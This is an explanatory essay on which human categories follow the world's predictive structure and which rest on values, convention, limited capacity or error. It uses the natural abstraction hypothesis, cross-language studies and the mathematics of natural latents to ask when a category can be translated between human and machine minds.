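# Unnatural human categories and how to communicate them to AI systems

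## What makes a category natural or unnatural

People sort the world into categories such as gases and liquids, dogs and cats, children and adults, or theft and borrowing. A category groups things, usually under one word, so that someone who has met a few members can guess what the next will be like. Some categories follow patterns that almost any careful observer would have reason to notice. Others have boundaries that depend on what people value, what they have agreed on, how much they can remember or what they have got wrong. The difference now matters in practice because people are trying to tell artificial intelligence (AI) systems what they mean and to understand the categories that those systems form on their own.

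The gas in a steel cylinder has a temperature, which is useful to any mind that needs to know whether the cylinder will burst, whatever that mind's senses or purposes. If the cylinder is stolen, that matters a great deal to a court, but the gas behaves exactly as it would in the rightful owner's hands. A mind could predict everything about the gas without ever forming the category "stolen".

### Summaries and clusters

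An abstraction, such as temperature, is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and drops the rest. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a computer. In principle, one could predict its behavior by tracking every electron in its chips. Engineers can predict it almost as well by tracking only the voltages at certain points. At a higher level of abstraction, they ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealized logical circuit. Occasionally the discarded detail matters and the summary fails. A category is also an abstraction, because calling an animal a dog keeps what dogs have in common and drops details such as this one's name and limp.

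Abstractions are part of a world model, the internal picture that a person or machine uses to predict what it will observe. Many quantities in a world model are latent variables, which a mind infers but never observes directly. For example, a person infers the temperature from the liquid rising in a thermometer, or a friend's happiness from a smile. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), pointed out that human values mostly concern latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about quantum states.

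In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute, such as mass, volume, color, and every letter of DNA. Robins resemble one another in thousands of ways, so their points cluster together. Sparrows and pigeons form clusters nearby, and penguins and ostriches lie further out. "Bird" names this group of clusters, which is far from the point for Abraham Lincoln. On Yudkowsky's account, the clusters came first, and people formed the category by noticing them.

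The cluster picture explains why definitions of everyday words have exceptions. Defining birds as "feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but it still leads a listener to the right cluster, which is all such a definition has to do. The picture also explains typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge something to be. A robin is near the center of the "bird" cluster, and a penguin is near the edge. A boundary case is something that is neither clearly in a category nor clearly outside it.

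A natural category can have boundary cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the host raised the example of whales, which people once counted as fish. Wentworth replied that whales lie at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. We can learn more about a whale's body shape from fish, but more about its genes or metabolism from mammals. On this view, the sign that a word has no natural category behind it would be that people who use it constantly confuse each other, because no two of them mean quite the same thing by it.

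The cluster picture has a gap, though, because whether things cluster depends on which attributes one measures and on what scale. A commenter on the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gave the example of colors that sit close together when plotted by red, green and blue components but scatter when plotted by hue, saturation and lightness. Clusters are natural only if something other than human habit determines which attributes and scale to use.

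### Information at a distance

Wentworth avoids having to choose a space by measuring how much information one part of the world gives about another, which stays the same however one stretches or relabels the axes. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth generalizes from such cases, defining a natural abstraction as the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it.

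Billiard balls show why so little about a system matters far away. Wentworth explained on AXRP that each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction, so an initial error of a nanometer soon makes the balls' positions impossible to predict. If the balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, chaos erases everything about their starting arrangement except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which cannot change. Physicists describe a gas with quantities of this kind. For a gas that exchanges heat with its surroundings, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives them as temperature, pressure and density. All three can be estimated from any small region of the gas, and once they are known, that region reveals almost nothing more about the other regions. A variable with both properties is called a natural latent, and the concept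 becomes important when one mind has to translate another's categories.

A mathematical result, the telephone theorem, makes the idea more exact. Let X₀ be the state of a thing and let X₁, X₂, X₃, … be the states of successive layers around it, where X₀ can affect each layer only through the layers before it. The information that a layer carries about X₀ can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. Since it also cannot drop below zero, it must level off. Information that leaks a little at every step eventually disappears, as in the children's game of whispering a message down a line, so only information passed on almost perfectly at each layer survives in the limit. The layers can also be later moments in time, or stretches of air along the beam of an antenna.

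The theorem is about the world, and Chan and colleagues extend it to minds with the example of a mouse running from a cat. Each of the cat's hairs moves in its own way, but noise swamps these effects before they reach the mouse, so tracking them wouldn't help it. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach the mouse, and it would matter just as much to a creature with quite different aims. Minds with different goals still have to make predictions from the same limited information.

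The framework has two remaining difficulties. Wentworth conceded on AXRP that it handles mathematical abstractions badly, since the concept of a group in algebra does not travel through space and lose detail on the way. The second difficulty is deciding which summaries deserve a name. A gear's temperature T and its rotation speed ω both survive at a distance, but so do infinitely many mixtures aT + bω. Chan and colleagues therefore list a separate assumption, that minds settle on a roughly discrete set of abstractions and ignore the mixtures in between. Much of the idea's practical promise depends on this assumption, because if concepts shaded into one another without gaps, pointing at one would always leave doubt about which neighbor the speaker meant.

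### The apple puzzle

The strongest everyday reason to believe in some such discrete set is how quickly children learn words. A child who is shown an apple once or twice and told "apple" will soon pick out other apples. Psychologists have documented that children generalize sensibly from one or a few examples of a new concept, as Zhou, Feinman and Lake note.

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky considers someone learning which days are good for tennis. Days differ in sky (three values) and in temperature, humidity and wind (two values each), which makes 24 kinds of day. There are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) ways to sort them into good and bad. A learner who treats all of these as possible can conclude nothing about a new kind of day from the others, and has to see all 24. If the learner considers only simple rules, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind",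 109 rules remain, and about seven well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one.

A one-megabyte image holds about eight million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible images of that size. A rule for "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not, which gives about 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. Each labeled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules. A learner who started with all of them would need about 2^8,000,000 labeled pictures to find the right one, while the child needs only two.

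So the child must start with a very short list of candidates. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the child forms this list by observing the world before anyone labels it. On their account, the child has already noticed that apples are a kind of thing, and only has to match the word to one of a few such kinds. They add that two people can agree on what "dog" means without having seen the same dogs, so it must be possible to learn the same category from different examples.

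This is a good argument that people share a short list of candidates, but a weaker argument that the list comes from the structure of the world. Human brains share an evolutionary history, which could have supplied some of the candidates or made certain groupings easy to see. A toddler also already has concepts such as food and solid objects, which narrow the candidates before the toddler sees the apple. Chan and colleagues therefore take fast word learning to support natural abstractions among humans, but treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

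### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates because each could fail without the others:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
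- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.

A category can be "natural" in the sense used here even if people made the things in it. Cars are probably a natural abstraction, because anyone trying to predict what happens on a modern street would need the concept of a car. Philosophers have long debated natural kinds, which are categories such as the chemical elements that exist independently of human goals, and they disagree about whether manufactured things can qualify.

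Few people dispute some form of abstractability, since engineering would be hopeless without it. Most of the argument is about convergence. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues against it using a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One player scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white, while another scores by making the middle black and the rim white. Even if they have identical senses and equally tight memory, the first player will probably form the category "top half" and the second "middle square". The essay concludes that minds share abstractions only if they also share senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which leaves the hypothesis with little to predict.

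In a comment on the essay, Wentworth accepts the point about surroundings but rejects the rest. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to need both concepts as their abilities grew. Wentworth argues that different goals should likewise stop mattering once a mind is capable enough across enough tasks, and accepts that the hypothesis would be false if such minds failed to converge. The game's grid of 36 squares does not require a broad range of abilities, so the game does not refute this version of the hypothesis, but it does show how much the hypothesis depends on what counts as "capable enough."

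Experiments on neural networks, the systems of simple connected units behind modern AI, give mixed evidence on whether different systems learn the same features. Networks trained separately often develop similar internal features, but Chan and colleagues also cite cases where networks with the same design, given the same data in the same order, learned different ones. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026) reports that researchers at the Swiss university re-examined the evidence that more capable models represent the world more alike, including what the similarity scores had measured, and found a less clear picture. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position. It suggests that minds may converge where they face similar pressures, as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast through water, but that this need not hold for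 all minds. An image classifier can agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples and still identify one as a toaster after a change that people barely notice.

The human-compatibility claim is that most human concepts are natural abstractions, and Wentworth expects some exceptions. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, any specific system of values, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, though some of the concepts it draws on may be. Nobody has counted how many everyday categories are natural and how many are unnatural. It would be a mistake to start by assuming that most are unnatural.

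### Four ways to miss

When a human category fails to follow the world's predictive structure, the cause may be values, convention, limited capacity or error. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

The category "weed" depends on values. Weeds are the plants a gardener does not want, and the neighbor may be growing the same dandelions for salad. A botanist could examine every plant in the garden and find no property of leaf, root or gene that all the weeds share and the other plants lack. Yudkowsky had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about unnatural categories. Values also influence which natural categories a mind forms, since an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no use for "tree". The hypothesis allows for that influence, but it has trouble with categories whose boundaries shift with preferences.

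Legal adulthood rests on convention. Growing up is real but gradual, nothing happens to the body on an eighteenth birthday, and a legislature could have picked another age. But people act on their conventions, so a category that is useless for predicting a physical thing can still be necessary for predicting what people will do. Anyone who wants to predict who will vote needs the line at eighteen, just as anyone who wants to predict where the police will take the steel cylinder needs "stolen". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly argues that aliens who studied life on Earth could be expected to acquire "money" and "promise".

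Limited capacity is harder to pin down, because it is part of the reason for every abstraction. A player with unlimited memory could win the grid game from a list of all 36 squares and would need no categories. Capacity makes a category unnatural only when the specific limits of human memory or vocabulary determine where its boundary falls. The casual word "bug" covers beetles, spiders and woodlice because most people have no reason to remember more, and a mind with more memory would separate them. Researchers study the tradeoff between simplicity and retained information with the information bottleneck, a method that measures how well a set of categories balances the two.

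Finally, a category may refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. Phlogiston was a latent variable in their world model that matched nothing in the world. "Ghost" may also refer to nothing, but it poses an added difficulty because some people care what ghosts want.

Many categories mix these causes. Murder involves a death, which a biologist could confirm, and an intention, which an observer has to infer. It also depends on the law and on moral judgments about which killings the law should excuse.

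### What has to be communicated

If a machine has already formed a category, as with apples, a person can teach it the matching word with a few examples. Examples of weeds from one garden will mislead a machine in the next, unless it also learns what the gardener wants. A single sentence of law conveys legal adulthood better than even a very large set of photographs of faces could. To learn "bug", the machine has to learn to ignore differences that it may represent well. No set of examples will convey phlogiston as a real substance, so the listener has to work out what the speaker was trying to explain. All of these cases involve the pointers problem, which is the problem of finding what in the world, or in another mind's world model, corresponds to a person's latent variables.

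Explaining a machine's categories to people meets the same obstacles. A neural network represents a word or other item as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the groupings among these lists may not match any human word. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and discusses evidence that image classifiers rely on predictive textures that people do not use. Some of these categories may be natural ones that people have never needed. Someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples, and a neologism, a new word for a concept that lacked one, might make a machine's category similarly easy to learn. Other machine categories may reflect quirks of a system's training or track more detail than a person can hold in mind, and a new word alone will not convey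 them.

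## How to test a human category against the world

Someone who wants to explain a category to a machine first needs to know whether the machine is likely to have formed it already. Five checks help to find out:

1. Decide what the category is supposed to help people predict.
2. Tell someone only that a thing belongs to the category, and count how many further features they can predict. Then see whether a rival category does better.
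3. Ask whether one member still gives information about another once you know that both belong.
4. Compare where people draw the line if they did not learn it from one another, especially speakers of unrelated languages.
5. Watch for people who use the word constantly and keep confusing each other.

A category can do well on some of these and badly on others, and most of the results are matters of degree.

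### How the checks work

Similarity has no meaning until someone decides what to predict. Take a whale, a tuna and a cow. A property can apply to some, all or none of them, which gives eight possible combinations. Four of the eight treat the whale and the tuna alike, by including both or leaving both out, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Someone who counted every conceivable property would therefore find all three animals equally similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this for any number of objects. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, because on such a count a duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does. Some objects are more alike than others only when there is a purpose, or some other reason, to favor certain properties.

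Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, describes a school photographer who groups children by height and a school cook who groups the same children by diet. Neither grouping is better in general. Taylor still rejects a category if it doesn't serve its purpose, or if a rival category serves that purpose better. For example, astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's personalities and futures, and this category fails because it predicts neither.

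When counting the predictions a category supports, one has to leave out the features that define it. Objects that weigh between three and four kilograms form a clear category, which includes newborn babies, small cats and cast-iron pans. But knowing that something belongs to it tells you its weight and very little else.

Even if you know that two stones are both jade, testing one can give you more information about the other. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, because people mistook them for one until a nineteenth-century chemist separated them. If a jeweler tests one stone from a supplier's tray and finds that it is jadeite, the others are probably jadeite too, which she could not have known from the word "jade" alone. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimeter and nephrite about 3.0, so someone who knew only that a stone was jade might guess 3.15, which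 is wrong for almost every piece. Copper is a much better category by this test, because once you know that two wires are pure copper, melting one gives you no new information about the temperature at which the other will melt.

Few broad categories pass this check completely. Two poodles have more in common than being dogs explains, and the extra similarity suggests a narrower category, the breed. The check doesn't require knowing what causes the similarity. Naturalists could tell that trees of the same species shared something that made them alike long before anyone could read DNA.

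Agreement between languages is stronger evidence that a category is natural when their speakers have had little contact. Disagreement doesn't always mean that a category is unnatural. *From Text to Thought* notes that Russian uses one word, *ruka*, for both the arm and the hand. Russian speakers can still tell an arm from a hand, and English speakers can still think of the whole limb, so both groupings may be natural even though the two languages have everyday words for different ones.

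People often don't notice their own confusion, which is the sign Wentworth proposed waiting for. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians, with questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two random people agreed only about half the time. The researchers then statistically grouped people with similar answers and estimated that the population has at least ten to thirty versions of each common noun. The chance that two people shared the same version of an animal word ranged from about 14% to 70%. Participants expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

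The experiments measured what people associate with a word, which can vary a great deal while the boundary of the category stays the same, so these results do not mean that "finch" or "seal" fails. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Two people can disagree about that and still pick out exactly the same animals. A better way to look for hidden confusion is to have people sort the same boundary cases separately and compare the results.

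### The whale

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the whale as an example of something humans may have categorized wrongly. On Wentworth's account, the whale belongs at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Each grouping is useful for some purposes.

Suppose a naturalist who has never seen a whale has to predict ten of its features, and can guess that it is like a typical fish or a typical mammal. Two of the features concern body shape. The whale's body tapers smoothly from head to tail, and it has fins where a typical mammal has legs. The other eight concern physiology. A whale breathes air, is warm-blooded, has a four-chambered heart, uses a diaphragm to breathe, gives birth to live young, feeds them milk, makes urine more concentrated than its blood, and has red blood cells without nuclei.

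| Guess | Wrong on shape (of 2) | Wrong on physiology (of 8) | Wrong in total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fish | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Typical mammal | 2 | 0 | 2 |

"Mammal" predicts the whale's features much better overall, but "fish" predicts its shape better. The totals depend on which features are listed and how much each mistake matters. If a mistake about shape counts more than four times as much as one about physiology, "fish" becomes the better guess across all ten features. An engineer who wants to copy how whales move through water might well weigh the mistakes that way.

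The naturalist could also avoid every mistake by using both categories, predicting a whale's shape from fish and its other traits from mammals. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré similarly proposes teaching children that whales are "mammalian fish". On this view, the old classification was not itself a mistake. A sailor could correctly infer from it that whales have fins, but would be wrong to infer that they lay eggs.

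Filan objected that biologists do not treat the whale as a borderline case. Wentworth answered that once people could read genes, ancestry became the most useful way to classify animals for most purposes. Wentworth added that it is useful to treat the branches of a family tree as exclusive, but that the underlying concepts of fish and mammal can overlap.

Ancestry does not give "fish" a clean boundary either. Biologists usually group an ancestor with all of its descendants, and the common ancestor of all fish was also an ancestor of every land vertebrate. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes a 2021 argument by Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He argued that if "fish" means everything descended from that ancestor, then frogs, birds and humans are fish. He considered this absurd and concluded that the word should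 group animals by visible features that matter to people, which would make dolphins fish.

Taylor concludes that biology does not settle whether whales are fish, because biologists have no formal category of fish from which to exclude them. Biologists also have no category of beautiful paintings, but nobody would infer that *The Last Supper* is not beautiful. Taylor also rejects the everyday category of fish, arguing that people stopped calling whales fish to match a scientific discovery that was never made. This second argument is weaker because Taylor considers only the reason people had for excluding whales, and anglers and cooks have other uses for the word.

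Dupré points out that many people do not count dolphins and porpoises as whales, mainly because they are too small. Yet a sperm whale is more closely related to a dolphin than to a blue whale. The line between whales and dolphins is a convention based on size, and the larger group that includes them all is better for predicting anatomy or ancestry. Size may still be the right property to use when predicting which animals could overturn a small boat.

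Comparisons between languages support the category "fish". *Folk Zoological Life-Forms and Linguistic Marking* (Brown, 1982) describes earlier evidence that languages tend to name fish, birds and snakes before any other broad groups of animals. A word for mammals tends to come later. People evidently notice an animal's build and habitat more easily than how its heart works. This pattern would make sense for any observer who had to start from an animal's outside, but it might also reflect human eyesight and hunting in particular.

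### Trees

The category "tree" fits ancestry even less well than "fish" does. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* (2021) explains that trees are scattered across the family tree of plants, among relatives that are not trees. Either the common ancestor of the maple and the mulberry was not a tree, or the common ancestor of the stinging nettle and the strawberry was one. The same puzzle arises for most pairs of plants.

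Someone who learns only that a plant is a tree can predict that it has a stiff trunk, casts shade, took years to grow, will probably live for decades, and could damage a roof if it fell. Ancestry is a poor guide to most of this, since an apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. It is a better guide to flower structure or leaf chemistry, so both ways of grouping plants are useful for predicting different things.

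These features also occur together for a reason. Plants compete for light, and one way to get more of it is to grow tall. A tall plant needs a strong stem, which takes time and material to build. Different lineages have repeatedly evolved this same combination of features, so a natural abstraction can come from a shared problem as well as from a shared ancestor.

"Tree" still has boundary cases. The whitebark pine grows upright in mild places and as a sprawling shrub high on mountains, and no sharp line separates shrubs from trees. Researchers also disagree about whether all peoples have the category. Brown claimed that "tree" and "bird" belong to a small set of universal categories, but Randall and Hunn dispute this in *Do life-forms evolve or do uses for life?* Their title suggests that such groupings may instead follow the uses people have for plants and animals.

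Another way to test a human category is to check whether a machine learns something similar. In at least one image-generating network, researchers could add or remove trees in a picture by changing a small group of internal units, which suggests that the network had formed something close to the human category. However, the network learned from photographs that people took, so this is not fully independent evidence.

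### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The test classed the whale as a fish for some purposes and a mammal for others, which casts doubt on the procedure. If the tester first has to choose what to predict, the result may depend more on that choice than on the world.

Biologists face this problem even with species. Taylor describes bears on three Alaskan islands that descend from female polar bears and male brown bears, and can breed with both. A biologist studying how polar bear DNA got into brown-furred animals needs to group the island bears with polar bears and brown bears, while one studying how polar bears adapted to life on the ice needs to leave the island bears out. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, describes a broader shift among philosophers toward defining kinds by how well they serve human interests, especially prediction. Chakravartty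 considers this defensible but incompatible with the traditional view that the world is already divided into kinds.

Temperature, pressure and volume can remain the best available summary of a gas even for someone with an unusual goal. Imagine someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour. Knowing the pressure barely helps her, because the molecule could be anywhere in the container at the same pressure. But no other measurement she can make will help either, because collisions quickly magnify even the smallest error, so her goal doesn't give her a better category. This result depends on the limits of her senses, since a being that could measure every molecule perfectly would not need the summary.

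*Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the role of the senses with two machines that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form the category "blue". But a capable mind can find other ways to get the same information, as people did with infrared light. A commenter on the essay points out that some people who are both deaf and blind learn to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face.

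Goals are harder to deal with. Wentworth argues in the comments that any environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that different agents use different ones. A mind can avoid a given abstraction by tracking all the underlying detail, which gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using a summary that doesn't match the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. On this account, a mind has to use the natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. A narrow agent may need only a few of them, while a very capable one needs nearly all and can learn the rest when they become useful.

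This reply would explain how a fish seller and a geneticist can classify the same whale differently without either of them inventing anything. It also predicts that if researchers trained many capable systems in one environment and varied their goals little by little, the systems should draw on the same discrete set of categories. If the categories instead changed smoothly with the goals, the set would not be discrete and the prediction would be false. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a related suggestion that small changes in goals might hardly affect a mind's categories, and that only extremely different goals would change them a lot. Its author had not found any work that measured this.

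Another commenter returns to the grid game, in which one player thinks in terms of the top half and the other in terms of the middle square, and argues that if both played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves. This is true, but it supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the same reasoning makes any category worth learning once somebody uses it, however arbitrary it is. The essay makes a similar point about honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find flowers. People can learn what the dances mean, but researchers who had set out to understand bees needed years of study to do so.

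A mind might also need natural abstractions to pursue its goals and unnatural categories to describe those goals. For example, a person who keeps Jewish dietary law needs the category "kosher animal" and has to know a good deal of natural history to apply it. But the natural history alone would not lead someone with no interest in the law to give that category special importance.

When the goal is communication, it makes sense to repeat the checks for several purposes and report which ones the category serves. "Mammal" helps answer very many questions about whales, so a capable machine probably has that category. "Fish", stretched to include whales, helps with fewer, and a speaker who means it that way should say so. Someone still has to choose which purposes to test, and no formula makes that choice neutral.

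### How often human categories fail

Comparing languages may show how many human categories are natural. If words just labeled divisions that everyone perceives, their meanings should match closely across languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this with 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they found the other words closest in meaning and checked whether its translation had the same neighbors. Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured objects matched less well.

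A word's neighbors depend on what people say about a thing as well as on which things the word covers. Two communities can apply "dog" to the same animals while one talks about dogs mostly as pets and the other as guards. So this result need not count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, even though the hypothesis might lead one to expect animals and plants near the top. The close match for family words doesn't prove that those categories are natural either, since words that form a tight system, such as "mother", "father" and "sister", will have similar neighbors wherever the system exists.

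How much languages agree also depends heavily on the method of comparison. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared word meanings in 53 languages. When the researchers described each word by its closeness to thirteen basic dimensions, such as color, smell, number and emotion, the average similarity between two languages was 0.63, on a scale where zero means no relation. It fell to 0.42 when they used each word's closeness to the whole vocabulary, and to 0.33 when they used only its hundred nearest neighbors. They chose the thirteen dimensions based on evidence about how human brains organize meaning, so the higher figure may partly reflect the brains that all speakers share.

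Fu and colleagues also found that some of the variation between languages correlates with climate, even after accounting for distance, culture and the history of the languages. These differences are consistent with the hypothesis, which predicts convergence only among minds in similar surroundings, because people who live with different weather, plants and animals have different things to summarize.

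*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis and colleagues, 2023) found that languages mostly agree about how meanings relate within one area of life but differ more in how they connect one area to another. *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication* (Steimer, 2023) reports that concrete meanings such as "hand", "tree" and "pot" varied less than abstract ones. This can only be a tendency, since number words are abstract but were among the best matched in the study by Thompson and colleagues. Emotion words can differ noticeably. *Beyond English* reports that "anger" is close to rage in English, closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and closer to pride in the Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian.

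The evidence therefore does not support the idea that most everyday concepts are unnatural, though we cannot estimate a percentage from it. Researchers have mostly measured associations, using common words that translate easily, which leaves out many of the concepts most likely to be unnatural. Words for concrete things probably name natural categories more often than words for emotions or public affairs do. In the experiments by Marti and colleagues, two people shared the same concept of a politician only 13% to 33% of the time, and they shared a concept more often for most of the animals. Disagreement about a politician may reflect different opinions of one clearly identified person. Wentworth suggested on AXRP that politics also produces unnatural categories, because social pressure pushes some words to be bad abstractions.

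## When one mind's category can be translated into another's

Two forecasters can give the same odds of rain every day while thinking about the weather in different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general problem that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal workings. A machine that predicts gardens as well as a gardener might therefore contain nothing that corresponds to "weed", or even to "plant". The checks in the previous section give evidence about whether a machine has formed a category, but no guarantee. The 2025 paper *Natural Latents*, which has the same title as Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 essay, proves when a guarantee is possible.

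### The guarantee

Call the two minds Alice and Bob. Both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of a gas or the same region at two times. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to everything they could observe there:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Each of them explains these observations with latent variables, and the two sets of latents need not resemble each other. The paper does require that each set meet a condition called mediation. For a latent Λ, this is:

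P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. "Jade" failed this test in the jeweler's tray because one stone still gave information about the next.

Redundancy is the condition that either part reveals the latent by itself:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are rules for reading the latent off each part. The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because you can tell the color from any one of them. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

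The main step in the proof is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is a quantity you can compute from either of them alone. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. Since you can compute R from either, R must be independent of itself once Λ is fixed. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of Λ determines the value of R.

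If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's, whatever concepts he uses. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂. X₁ mediates because someone who knows all of X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, and the same is true with the two swapped. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if her latent can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which means it is redundant. So as long as both latents mediate, Alice is guaranteed a translation if and only if her latent is natural.

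The guarantee holds in only one direction, and Bob may know much that Alice's latent leaves out. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

It also follows that a natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts and the largest that can be recovered from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, not a proof, for why different minds might settle on natural latents. A mind with little room to store or pass on information can use the smallest sufficient summary, and a mind that must cope with missing inputs can use whatever it can recover from any of them. The same reasoning applies to science, with Alice as a physicist today and Bob as a future physicist. A concept that is a natural latent over things the old theory predicted correctly will still be expressible in a new theory that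 explains the same things.

### Three coins

Flip three fair coins, a, b and c. The first observable shows a and b, and the second shows a and c.

| Latent | Mediates? | Readable from (a, b)? | Readable from (a, c)? | Bits missing if you know only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| (a, b) | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| b | No | Yes | No | 1 |

The latent "a" is natural because you can learn it from either observable and, once you know it, the remaining parts, b and c, are independent. The latent "(a, b)" also mediates, because it determines the first observable and leaves nothing for the second to add. But it isn't natural, because you can't learn b from the second observable. If Alice thinks in terms of (a, b) and Bob's only latent is a, he lacks b, which is one bit of information, as much as a fair coin flip. If their latents are swapped, Bob can recover Alice's category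 by ignoring b.

Let a be the botany that two neighboring gardens share, b what the first gardener wants to grow, and c what the second wants to grow. The first gardener's category "weed" is then much like (a, b), because it depends on both the botany and what that gardener wants. A machine that has learned only a can have a full botanical description of dandelions and still lack that category.

The example also shows when exact natural latents exist. The two observables must always agree on some quantity, here the value of a, and must be independent once you know it. Many pairs of observables don't meet both conditions.

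### Two batches of a thousand flips

Real categories rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem would be of little use without a version that tolerates error. Wentworth and Lorell measure both kinds of error in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that the latent leaves unexplained. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest amount that someone who sees only one part would still not know about R. With two observables, the uncertainty about R that remains after learning Λ is at most:

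ε_med + 2ε_red

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small gaps in the translation.

In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The two medians nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair.

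Averaged over all possible outcomes, someone who has seen only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about the median of the first. A rough check agrees. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and roughly one bit is then missing, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. Doubling 0.058 gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits on what someone who knows the bias could still be missing about the median. Treating the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch reveals its own median perfectly.

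The median is not a natural latent. If we know only that heads won both batches, the coin could still land heads 55% or 95% of the time, so one batch would help to predict the other. The median still translates, because the proof that a mediator determines R doesn't assume that R mediates. The proof also covers any other crude category that anyone can read off either part. A category like (a, b) may not translate, because it contains details that only one part reveals.

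The bias is only approximately a natural latent, because no batch of 1,000 flips will reveal its tenth decimal place. If each batch is a single flip, the bias is not even approximately a natural latent, since one flip reveals very little about it. Wentworth and Lorell make a related point about a die rolled 1,000 times. Their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so it is better to treat the rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

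### When the guarantee fails

A category without the guarantee may still be translatable. Bob's latent omits b, but he can see b whenever he looks at the first observable, so Alice only has to tell him to check the second coin as well. Similarly, a machine that has never formed the category "weed" can learn to watch what the gardener pulls up. But without the guarantee, Alice can't be sure that Bob has already formed the category, so she has to supply the rule, and he needs access to the observations or a record of them.

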